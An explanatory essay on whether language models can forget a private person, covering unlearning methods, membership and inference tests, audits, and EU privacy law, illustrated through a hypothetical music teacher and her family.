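Unlearning became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen3.5-27B, average effectiveness across the five algorithms fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. With one algorithm, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the search found a smaller share of the routes to the additional targets. The problem could be much worse for a company that receives thousands of requests.

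### Forgetting a whole person

Mara asked the developer to forget everything about her. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* proposes a way to remove all of a model's information about a person at once. The usual editing techniques calculate a separate change to the model's parameters for each fact. These changes can conflict, so the model may stop answering one question about Jackie Chan but still answer it when it is worded differently.

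*Consistency-Aware Editing* proposes a method that collects facts about the person from Wikidata and writes each one in several ways. For each sentence, the method looks for a change that makes the model answer "Unknown". A penalty keeps these changes similar, and the method combines them into a single update. The paper reports better forgetting than earlier methods on two benchmarks, using only tens of sentences per person.

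This method suits celebrities better than Mara, who is not in Wikidata, so a developer would first have to compile a list of facts about her. The method also starts from facts directly about the person, so Mara's list would not include Eva's illness, which is a fact about Eva.

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, tests whether someone can still recover a person after unlearning. It covers seven unlearning methods and six models, and gives each invented person 24 images and written records. On the four-billion-parameter model, reconstruction rose from 71.1% to 75.6% after unlearning, but that is only two more correct answers out of 45 and may be due to chance. It is clearer that reconstruction hardly changed when direct recall fell by more than half. Guessing can't explain most of the correct answers, since the same model scored only 24.4% before it learned the profiles.

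On the larger, eight-billion-parameter version of the same model, the method cut reconstruction from 71.1% to 33.3%, close to the 28.9% the model scored before learning the profiles. But correct answers to direct questions about the people it was supposed to remember also fell, from 100% to 64%.

The direction of a question also mattered. Sun and colleagues looked at facts that the four-billion-parameter model could originally recall in both directions. After unlearning, it could still give the fact 40% of the time when asked about the person, but it could name the person every time when asked about the fact. A similar model might no longer answer "What does Mara Lind grow in her garden?" but still answer "Which music teacher in Gothenburg writes about her pear trees?"

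Facts that people had in common were harder to unlearn than unique ones. Averaged over several models, at least one kind of question still recovered a person's gender every time and nationality 83% of the time, but an ID number only 31% of the time. Guessing explains part of this, because a model that retains other people's profiles can still guess the common answers. In 16 of 20 comparisons, more information survived when Sun and colleagues removed five people than when they removed one.

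### Facts that unlearning only hides

A fact can return through deduction, or because the model never lost it. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a US regulator had made public. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to the personal details in the emails and checked how many of those details the model could still give. They checked again after a short period of further training, which anyone can do on a model with published parameters.

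| Model | Details given in answer to direct questions | Details given after further training | Score on questions about the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4% | 57.6% | 24.6 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

On direct questions, NPO matched the model trained without the emails, but the further training brought back almost everything. RMU held up much better but left the model far worse at answering questions about the news. The 13.1% for the model trained without the emails shows how much to discount these figures. It can't come from the emails in the experiment, but it may come from predictable address formats or copies of the emails in Llama's original training data.

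The gap between the two tests was over 50 percentage points for 15 of the 19 methods. Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the last few of the model's 28 layers and left the information in the earlier ones. They designed a method that worked from the twentieth layer onwards, which reduced recovery to between 30% and 34% with no loss on the news questions. That is still more than twice the retrained model's figure.

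The choice of retain term also mattered. When NPO was combined with a retain term that keeps the model close to its original predictions, direct recall fell only from 14.5% to between 12% and 14%. Chen and colleagues suggest that preserving the predictions also preserved access to the private details.

Chen and colleagues put only some of the personal details in the forget set, but the model forgot the others to almost the same extent. It tended to forget more of the details that had pulled its parameters in directions similar to those of the forget set during training, with a correlation of 0.73 when the unlearning method was gradient ascent. How much the model forgot about a person had almost no relation to that person's position in the network of who emailed whom.

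If this holds for other data, unlearning Mara's phone number might affect the model's knowledge of strangers' phone numbers more than its knowledge of Jonas. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that unlearning a family relationship did more harm to a model's knowledge of other family relationships than to its knowledge of birthplaces and jobs. A request could therefore make the model less accurate about people who have no connection with the person who made it.

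Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught models invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, then made them unlearn some. After a form of gradient ascent, one model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers could still recover nearly 97% of the unlearned postcode information by examining the probabilities inside the model. NPO left weaker traces, and with a model trained without the data, the researchers could do no better than chance. The 97% is a rough figure because the postcode test covered only five people and gave credit for partly correct postcodes, but the contrast with the retrained model is clear.

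Hu and colleagues point out that private identifiers, unlike most knowledge, are largely independent of each other. Nobody can work out Mara's social insurance number from Jonas's. Removing an identifier would therefore be enough if the developer found every copy. But a model can lose every sentence that states Mara's relationship to Eva and still contain the facts that imply it.

How a developer prepares the training text also affects what it can remove later. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on the same facts in different forms. Unlearning worked better when the models had been trained on several wordings of each fact, and worse when the fact shared a passage with others that the model was supposed to keep. Jonas's posts mix facts in this way, since a single paragraph may mention Mara's move, Eva's birthday and his own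 work. A developer could split such passages before training, but it would have to guess which facts someone might later want to erase.

### Known routes and unknown ones

There is a reasonable case for optimism. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found no method that could deeply unlearn one family fact without losing more than a fifth of the others. In 2026, Wang and colleagues weakened the routes to 100 facts at once and left 89% of nearby answers unchanged on one model. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, and weakening routes is easier than closing them all. But researchers can now measure how well unlearning works on the target facts and how much other knowledge it destroys. A developer could use these measurements to tell Mara which facts it would have to delete and whom else those facts concern.

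These measurements depend on knowing the routes, which is a reason for pessimism. Harry Potter is unusually convenient because seven books set out the characters' families, so Wang and colleagues could compare their search with a network built from the text. Nobody has a comparable network of facts about Mara. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 usable routes, about half as many as the 2,794 in the Harry Potter network, and it found none for seven of the 100 targets.

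Even a good search can miss some indirect routes. If it finds each route with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of finding them all when there are five and a 12% chance when there are 20.

There may be fewer indirect routes to facts about Mara than to facts about a famous character, which should make unlearning easier. A model may have learned her mother's name only from Jonas's posts. But it will probably be less confident in such facts, and Wei and colleagues found that even uncertain facts can support an inference. Including these in a search will reveal more routes but also lead to more proposed deletions.

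The minimum-cut method looks for chains of facts about particular people and things, but a model might also guess Mara's income from what it has learned about thousands of other music teachers. That guess doesn't depend on any single fact that the method could remove, and removing the general pattern would affect everyone it describes. The method also can't remove a fact that the user supplies or that the chatbot finds on the web, so the developer would still need a filter for those facts.

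The optimistic reading therefore fits a request to forget a few specific facts, while the pessimistic reading fits a request to forget a person. A developer could weaken the links it finds between Mara and her mother's illness, but it could not honestly promise to have found them all. It would also have to decide whether the model should forget that Eva is Mara's mother or that Eva is ill, and either choice affects Eva as well as Mara.

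## Whether anyone can check that a person has been removed

Suppose the developer tells Mara that its model has forgotten her. She can ask the chatbot about herself, but if it gives no answer, she can't tell whether the information is gone, a filter has blocked it or a different question would have worked. Researchers have developed more systematic tests, but most of them check only whether a particular text was in the training data, while Mara wants to know whether the model still has information about her from any text.

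### How a membership test works

A model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it, so a low loss on Mara's blog is some evidence that the blog was in the training data. But loss also depends on how predictable the writing is, so a recipe blog full of stock phrases can have a low loss even in a model that was never trained on it.

LiRA, the method that Hayes and colleagues scaled up, corrects for this with reference models, about half of them trained with the blog and half without. Each group's losses on the blog form a rough bell curve, and the tester calculates

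ratio = height of the "with" curve at the developer's loss / height of the "without" curve at that loss

Suppose the average loss is 2.90 for models trained with the blog and 3.00 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the developer's model has a loss of 2.92, that loss is about 3.3 times as likely with the blog in the training data as without it. The tester calls the blog a *member* if this ratio is above some threshold.

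The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 blogs, of which only 20 were in the training data, and every blog has the same two curves as Mara's:

| Loss below which the test flags a blog | False positive rate | True positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
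|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.950 | 16% | 84% | 17 | 1,583 | 1% |
| 2.884 | 1% | 37% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 2.845 | 0.1% | 14% | 3 | 10 | 22% |

So few of the blogs were in the training data that even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If half of them had been, about 97% of flags would be correct at the same false positive rate.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented test in the table has an AUC of 0.92, much higher than real tests achieve on language models in ordinary conditions.

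### Results on language models

Some early tests appeared to work well, with AUCs of around 0.8, but many used older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. One such test set, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia data from before 2017 with data from after 2023 (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *OLMo-Detect*). A program can tell these apart by looking for mentions of recent events. Das and co-authors later showed that simple classifiers with no access to the language model could beat the best reported tests on several such datasets. When Duan and co-authors compared training data with held-out text from the same sources in 2024, the tests often did little better than guessing.

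Those tests did not use reference models trained for the purpose, but that can't be the only reason they failed. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each main test, and their AUCs still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary conditions. Repetition made texts easier to detect. In one 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in that model's training data, 713 were in it, but Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 with a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A tester might therefore detect a trace of Mara's blog in a model that would almost never reproduce a passage from it.

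Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests for whether a model had trained on a text. They matched the texts it had trained on with texts it had not, by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved as models grew from one billion to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed at 32 billion. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of comparison texts can affect the result more than whether the model trained on the text.

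The most direct evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2, a model whose developer has published its training data and the order in which the model processed them. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter version, but swapped in one document from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs, chosen by coin toss. The published model was a near-perfect reference because it had processed the same data apart from the swaps.

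Even with this reference, the AUC for documents the model had processed once was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of them. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the test's flags would be wrong, compared with 21% if half the candidates had been. Without a reference model, the best test had an AUC of 0.566. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise concludes that LiRA is more useful for ranking texts by risk than for reliably identifying a few that were in the training data.

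Some texts were much easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Texts were also easier to detect when they were repeated. The test detected about 6% of papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Mara's blog would therefore be easiest to detect if many other sites had copied it, but deleting the original would also achieve the least in that case.

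### Pooling one person's texts

One document provides weak evidence, but a test can combine the many posts on a blog. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a less suitable reference, the published version of the model from before the last stage of training.

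To run such a test, Mara would need texts that closely resemble her posts and that the developer could not have used. For future models, she could write posts in similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which one to publish. For posts already online, she would have to find substitutes, and poor ones could mislead her. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on scientific papers also made similar papers, which they had kept out of the training data, more predictable to it. This effect was almost twice as large as the additional effect of training on a paper itself. A model trained on other people's gardening blogs might therefore appear to have trained on Mara's.

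Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, designed a test that doesn't need the training texts at all. The tester collects other texts by the same person, such as emails, and calculates

score = average of log(*p*(*x*) / *p*ᵣ(*x*))

Here *x* is one of the texts, *p*(*x*) is its probability under the developer's model, and *p*ᵣ(*x*) is its probability under a similar model trained without the person's data. If three of Mara's emails are 2, 1.5 and 1.2 times as probable under the developer's model, the score is 0.43. A high score suggests that the model has learned how she writes.

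Kandpal and colleagues tested models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset. The AUC was 0.88 for the Enron emails, 0.66 for news articles, where each website counted as a "user", and 0.56 for Reddit comments. People were easier to detect if they had supplied a large share of the data or wrote distinctively. The Enron dataset had only 136 users, compared with 5,194 for Reddit. For simulated Reddit users who repeated the same ten-token phrase in every comment, the AUC rose to 0.65. Mara would likewise be easier to detect if she ended every post with the same line about her pear trees.

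The Reddit result is the best guide to Mara's case, but it is probably optimistic because her share of a large commercial model's training data would be far smaller than any Reddit user's share in this experiment.

### Why membership is the wrong question for a person

Even a perfect membership test would not show Mara whether the model had forgotten her. If the developer deletes her blog but Jonas has pasted her paragraph about pruning into one of his posts, the test may still flag the paragraph because of his copy. Similarly, retrained models could still complete some deleted passages from near-copies.

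A negative result is no more conclusive, because the model can still learn where she lives from Jonas's posts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text. A tester could run the same test on Jonas's and Eva's posts, but would have to find them first, and would still miss any other posts that nobody had thought to check.

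Membership tests therefore fit the own-data view reasonably well, since on that view all that matters is whether the model depends on the blog. They fit the other aims poorly, because those concern what someone can learn about Mara from the model.

### Asking about the person

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, proposed a test for whether any text in a model's training data contained information about a person. The tester gives the model a few clues about the person and asks questions based on techniques for interviewing witnesses and suspects. A classifier then decides based on how similar the answers are in meaning. The test requires only the model's ordinary answers, and its AUC for people was as high as 0.97.

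That is far better than the results for single documents, but the theory behind the test assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone missing from its training data. This assumption is too strong, because Kim and colleagues' comparison model answered nearly a quarter of direct questions about invented authors it had never encountered. A positive result also can't show whether the information came from Mara or her brother.

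Staufer's test, which uses a dataset called WikiMem, checks particular facts instead. The main experiment covered occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. It put each fact into 11 differently worded sentences and compared the true answer with 100 false ones.

The average score on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters was 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. Scores rose unevenly with model size. For lesser-known people, they were 4.4% on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 11.7% on the one with 6.9 billion and 9.5% on the one with 12 billion.

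A model scores well on these measures only if it gives the right answer consistently. If one success in 11 wordings is enough, the rate for well-known people on the Llama model rises above 80%. This more lenient count is closer to Mara's concern, because a curious neighbour needs only one question that works, but it is also more easily raised by lucky guesses. A model that ranked the answers at random would succeed at least once about 10% of the time if the wordings were independent, so an auditor should compare the result with that of a model that has no data about Mara.

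In an audit like this, the auditor also has to know which facts to look for. Mara would have to tell the auditor about her mother's illness before the auditor could check whether the model connects Mara with Huntington's disease. Even if the auditor found nothing under Mara's name, the model might still contain both facts from which a user could infer her risk.

### Auditing an unlearned model

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates two things for a developer to check after using an unlearning method. The first is whether an outsider can distinguish a text the model has unlearned from one it never processed. An outsider who can train reference models can test this by querying the final model. The second is whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. That comparison requires retrained models, so in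 practice it needs the developer's cooperation.

Many audits choose texts at random, which can make unlearning look safer than it is. Naderloui and colleagues instead chose especially vulnerable texts. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, their test detected up to 54% of the short word sequences they had targeted, at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter audit based on deliberately mislabelled texts, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to learn such a label from any other text. In one case, the new audit detected 17.2% of the unlearned texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.6% for an earlier audit. In the worst cases, it detected over 70%. Only full retraining removed the texts thoroughly.

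Du and colleagues tested models that sort texts into categories, so their percentages may not apply to a chatbot. But the worst case is relevant to private people, because a model can't work out Mara's phone number from general knowledge, just as it can't work out a wrong label.

An auditor with access to the parameters can also look for changes inside the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much small changes to a model's parameters affected its loss on a text, before and after unlearning. They compared the texts to be forgotten with closely related texts that the model should keep.

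In one experiment on hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% for the texts to be forgotten. Another changed it by 6.4% for those texts and by 6.6% for the related ones. In Mara's case, a result like that could mean the model's knowledge of her family had changed as much as its knowledge of her. But Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large change does not prove removal. A small change is also inconclusive, because removing a few lightly learned texts may require little change.

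### Evidence the developer could give Mara

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a developer owes the person evidence of deletion. They propose measuring the difference between the original and unlearned models:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of [log *p*₀(token) − log *p*ᵤ(token)]

Here *p*₀ is the token's probability in the original model and *p*ᵤ is its probability in the unlearned model. If "Gothenburg" is a single token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the gap is 4.6. The evidence is good if the gap is large for Mara's data and close to zero for data the model should keep.

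Tiwary and colleagues tested 11 unlearning methods, and none did well on this measure while also forgetting the target data, preserving other knowledge and hiding which data had been unlearned. They therefore added a training step that widens the gap directly, penalising the model until the gap for the forget set reaches 6. A gap of that size makes each token about 400 times less probable on average.

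A gap that anyone could observe would reveal whose data the developer had unlearned. To hide it, the final system uses the original model to draft each answer, rejects the draft if its gap is too large, and tries again without the words in that draft. This improved most of the scores, but it is a poor basis for telling Mara that the developer has deleted her data. The system suppresses what the original model learned about her, but that model still holds all of it and still writes the answers.

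The gap also shows only that two models differ. A developer can train a model to make "Gothenburg" improbable in the tested sentence and still leave ways for a user to infer it. Only the developer holds the models needed to calculate the gap, so Mara would have to trust the developer's result or find someone with the access to repeat the calculation.

### How unlearning can expose what it removed

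Unlearning can itself leak information to someone who has both versions of the model. Suppose the loss on Mara's blog rises from 2.92 to 3.00 after an update, while the loss on similar blogs hardly changes. A user with these scores could infer that the blog was in the original training data and that someone had asked for its removal.

Du and colleagues tested this with texts that a model had unlearned and texts it had never processed. In one setting, where the developer had retrained the model from scratch, they correctly identified more than 27 unlearned texts on average for each mistake, using only the scores from before and after unlearning. Retraining removes text most cleanly, but a clean removal can also produce a clear difference between the two versions of the model.

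Someone with the model's parameters from before and after unlearning may be able to recover the unlearned text. Du and colleagues trained models on 1,000 texts, unlearned one, and searched for a text that would explain the change in the parameters. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn the text, they recovered about 81% of its words from a Pythia model and between 38% and 44% from an OPT model of similar size. They assumed that the attacker knew which unlearning method the developer had used.

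A commercial update would usually change many other things at once, which should make one person's removal harder to find. A developer could also process requests in batches and withdraw the old model, although it can't withdraw parameters that people have already downloaded.

The risk could extend to Eva. If the developer made the model forget Eva's illness to protect Mara, someone comparing the two versions might notice that the illness and Mara's relationship to Eva had both disappeared. This could draw attention to the link the developer was trying to remove.

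### What each party can verify

| Who is checking | Access needed | What they could verify today | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | The chatbot's answers, and token probabilities if the service provides them | Whether particular questions reveal facts about her | Whether a filter is hiding the facts, and whose text they came from |
| The company that trained the model | Training data, both versions of the model, and enough computing power to train reference models | Whether the blog and close copies are in the data, and how the model compares with reference models on chosen facts | Whether it has missed a mention of her or an indirect route to a fact |
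| A regulator | The company's data, training records and models | Whether the company's searches and tests give the same results when repeated | Whether the records are complete, along with everything the company could have missed |

Searching the training data is a more reliable way to check for Mara's own data than testing the model. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for passages that shared at least 40 consecutive words with their documents. A company could search for Mara's blog in the same way, and a regulator could repeat the search. The search would find direct copies but could miss Jonas's account of her move.

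A regulator would also need to know that the company had trained the model on the data it handed over. Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct the order in which OLMo processed its data because the developer had published the necessary details. Most commercial developers do not publish these details, so a regulator would have to obtain them. A membership test on a large collection of texts could then provide a cross-check, for example by suggesting that the model had trained on a whole website missing from the company's records.

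Many companies build products on models that someone else trained, and they may have a model's parameters but not its training data. Such a company could test what the model reveals about Mara, but it would have to ask the original developer whether her blog was in the training data.

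## What privacy law requires to be erased

In the EU, Mara Lind's rights cover much of what other people have written about her, and perhaps also something her mother wrote only about herself. But regulators and lawyers disagree about what a developer must do to a model already trained on those texts. California gives people a much narrower right to deletion, although its definition of personal information, unlike the EU's, mentions AI systems.

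### Whose data a text is

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, no matter who supplied it. One text can be the personal data of several people. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the personal data of both of them. By the same reasoning, the birthday picture that Jonas posted is the personal data of both Mara and Eva, even though the own-data view leaves it under Jonas's control.

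The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list three ways information can relate to someone: through its content, purpose or effect. Jonas's posts about Mara's move relate to her through their content, because they describe her. Eva's post describes only Eva, but information about a relative relates to a person through its purpose if someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate or influence that person. The post therefore relates to Mara once an insurer reads it to assess her application. Even without such a purpose, it could relate to her through its effect, if there is a concrete possibility that someone will treat her differently as a result.

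Mara must also be identifiable. The EDPB asks whether someone could distinguish her from other people by means they are reasonably likely to use, including combining sources. A developer that has Eva's post and Jonas's posts can connect Eva's post with Mara, but a researcher who receives it without Eva's name, and has no realistic way to find out who wrote it, cannot make that connection. The same post can therefore be Mara's personal data for the developer but not for the researcher.

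The EDPB's predecessor noted in 2007 that a parent's illness can be information about a child. Its example was a dead woman's haemophilia, which can indicate that her living son has the disease too. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so Eva's post would stop being her personal data when she died, but it could still be Mara's.

The GDPR can thus cover correlated data from a close relative, but it probably doesn't cover correlated data from strangers. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from anonymised records of old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who isn't in the records. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the old records do not become data about the applicant. If a model estimates Mara's income from posts by thousands of other music teachers, she may have rights over the estimate, but she can't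 have the teachers' posts erased.

### Sensitive facts that no text states

The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice had to decide whether these categories include facts that a reader must deduce from other data.

The case came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded organisation had refused to file a declaration of interests. The national ethics commission would have published part of the declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. In 2022 the Court held that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can deduce one from the other. The protection therefore covers sensitive facts that people can infer from other data.

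A partner's name usually reveals the fact by itself, but a reader needs both Jonas's posts and Eva's post to learn about Mara's risk of Huntington's disease, and even then learns only a probability. That uncertainty may not matter much, because in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. The GDPR's preamble also lists "disease risk" as an example of health data. A statement that Mara may have inherited Huntington's disease is therefore very likely to be health data about her.

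It is less clear whether Jonas's posts become health data if someone could combine them with Eva's. If they do, almost any post that names a relative could be sensitive, since most families include someone with an illness. C-184/20 does not settle where the limit is.

One exception covers sensitive data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. Eva did this when she wrote on an open forum, so a developer could rely on the exception for data about her. It would not cover the inference about Mara, because she has published nothing about her health.

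### When an organisation has to erase

Being someone's personal data does not make a text erasable. Article 17 of the GDPR gives six grounds for erasure, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists. They apply if:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis;
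- the person successfully objects to the processing;
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Mara never consented to the training, so she has no consent to withdraw. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows processing without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh the organisation's. Mara can object, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. An objection is her most promising ground for erasure, and it applies to Jonas's posts about her as well as to her blog.

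An organisation can also refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for any of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal duty or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; or legal claims. The exception for freedom of expression matters most here. If Mara asked the company that hosts Jonas's page to delete his posts, the company could argue that he has a right to write about his own family.

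The developer's argument is weaker, because Jonas's page stays online whether or not a model trains on it. A developer could reply that people now get information from chatbots much as they do from search engines, so removing a person from a model limits what the public can learn. That is a serious argument for keeping a politician's voting record in a model, but it has little force for a music teacher's move to Gothenburg.

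Eva's post is the most difficult of the three. Mara could argue that it relates to her, but erasing it would also remove Eva's account of her own illness. A regulator could avoid this conflict by leaving Eva's post alone and requiring the developer to remove the name of Mara's mother from Jonas's posts, which would break the link.

An organisation that erases personal data must also tell everyone to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*). If it has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them. Jonas is a source of the data, not a recipient, so the developer does not have to contact him, and Mara's request to the developer does not oblige him to take anything down.

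These duties may not reach far. Companies adapt published models and pass them on, often without telling the original developer. Grasshoff and colleagues call these adapted models "models in the dark" and note that companies seldom know anyone more than one step away in the chain. A developer could notify everyone it knows about and still leave Mara's data in dozens of derived models.

### How organisations handle requests

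In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations respond to erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB describes overall compliance as "average". Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, while the others mainly gathered facts.

The findings suggest that Mara could have trouble getting data erased even from ordinary databases. Some online newspapers refused requests by citing freedom of expression, but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy. Some organisations used anonymisation instead of deletion, but only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes.

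One of the seven recurring problems in the report resembles the problem of erasing data from an AI model, although none of the seven concerns AI models directly. Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-up copies, which an organisation can't always edit safely. The EDPB accepts this, but expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores from a back-up. A developer that leaves Mara's blog in an existing model and excludes it from the next one takes much the same approach. The important difference is that strangers can question a model every day, while a back-up normally sits unused.

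### Whether a model contains personal data

Mara can ask a developer to delete her texts from its datasets, whatever the model's parameters contain. The right to erasure applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data.

In July 2024, the data protection authority in Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that the numerical relationships a model learns between tokens no longer refer to any particular person. It concluded that people therefore can't demand erasure from the model, although they still have rights over the training data and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

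This position is practical because Mara could still complain if a chatbot told her neighbour where she lives, and no one would have to search billions of parameters. But it is hard to reconcile with experiments in which models reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Personal data can be stored in a form that doesn't look like personal data, such as an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can read.

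The EDPB took a different position in December 2024, in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. As Grasshoff and colleagues quote it, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to output information about anyone. A developer may still call the model anonymous, but only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about people whose data trained it and the likelihood of getting such data through queries, intentionally or not, are insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

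Jonas's posts about Mara are her personal data too, so she counts as someone whose data trained the model even if the developer never used her blog. The Opinion's protection therefore extends beyond what she wrote. According to the Opinion, authorities may order a developer to erase part of an unlawfully processed dataset. If that is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

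Courts have reached different answers to a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the parameters of OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that the models could reproduce. In the same month, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. Neither judgment concerned personal data, but both show that a ruling can depend on how the court interprets "contain".

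### The EDPB's comparison with and without a person

The draft guidelines on anonymisation add a test for whether a model's answer about Mara comes from data about her. The EDPB applies its "No Inference" criterion to AI models as well as statistics. The criterion is violated when someone prompts a model and obtains an inference that is both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under examination, and cannot be obtained from general knowledge or data about the population at large.

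Ideally, the developer would trace how the model reached its answer. If the developer can't, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the model, one produced from all the original data and one without any records relating to the person. If an inference about the person works equally well with both, it comes from data about the population and not from the person's data.

This is a version of the retraining baseline, but the developer would have to leave out much more than Mara's blog. The following figures are invented:

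| What someone asks the model about Mara | Trained on everything | Trained without her blog | Trained without any text relating to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it says she lives in Gothenburg | 90% | 85% | 6% |
| Its estimate of the chance that she carries the Huntington's variant | 50% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Probability that it says she earns a typical music teacher's salary | 70% | 70% | 70% |

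The EDPB's comparison, between the first and last columns, shows that the first two answers rely on data relating to Mara and the salary estimate does not. A developer that compared only the first two columns would instead conclude that almost nothing in the model depends on her data. The second row is the same whether or not the developer treats Eva's post as relating to Mara, because removing Jonas's posts already breaks the link between the two.

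A method violates the EDPB's criterion if it is accurate and confident enough for someone to treat a person differently, even if it isn't certain and works on only one person in the dataset. A 50% risk of a fatal disease could easily lead an insurer to treat Mara differently. By contrast, the EDPB gives the example of a method that gets one employee's salary right without showing which employee earns it, and says that this does not identify anybody. For the same reason, a model that guesses Gothenburg for every Swedish name would not violate the criterion.

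Two other parts of the draft would make it hard to call a large model anonymous. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so a single memorised phone number could bring a whole model under the GDPR. The EDPB also includes friends and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, because they often know things that outsiders don't. A developer therefore can't assume that the person asking about Mara knows only her name.

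The comparison has the drawback that the developer must train another model. If neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the EDPB lets the developer show instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The developer could show this for Mara's salary but not for her address.

### Text that developers take from the web

A developer probably obtained all three kinds of data by web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) mention personal blogs and discussion forums, so they cover Mara's blog and Eva's post. According to Hengesbaugh's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026. The guidelines were still a draft in early December.

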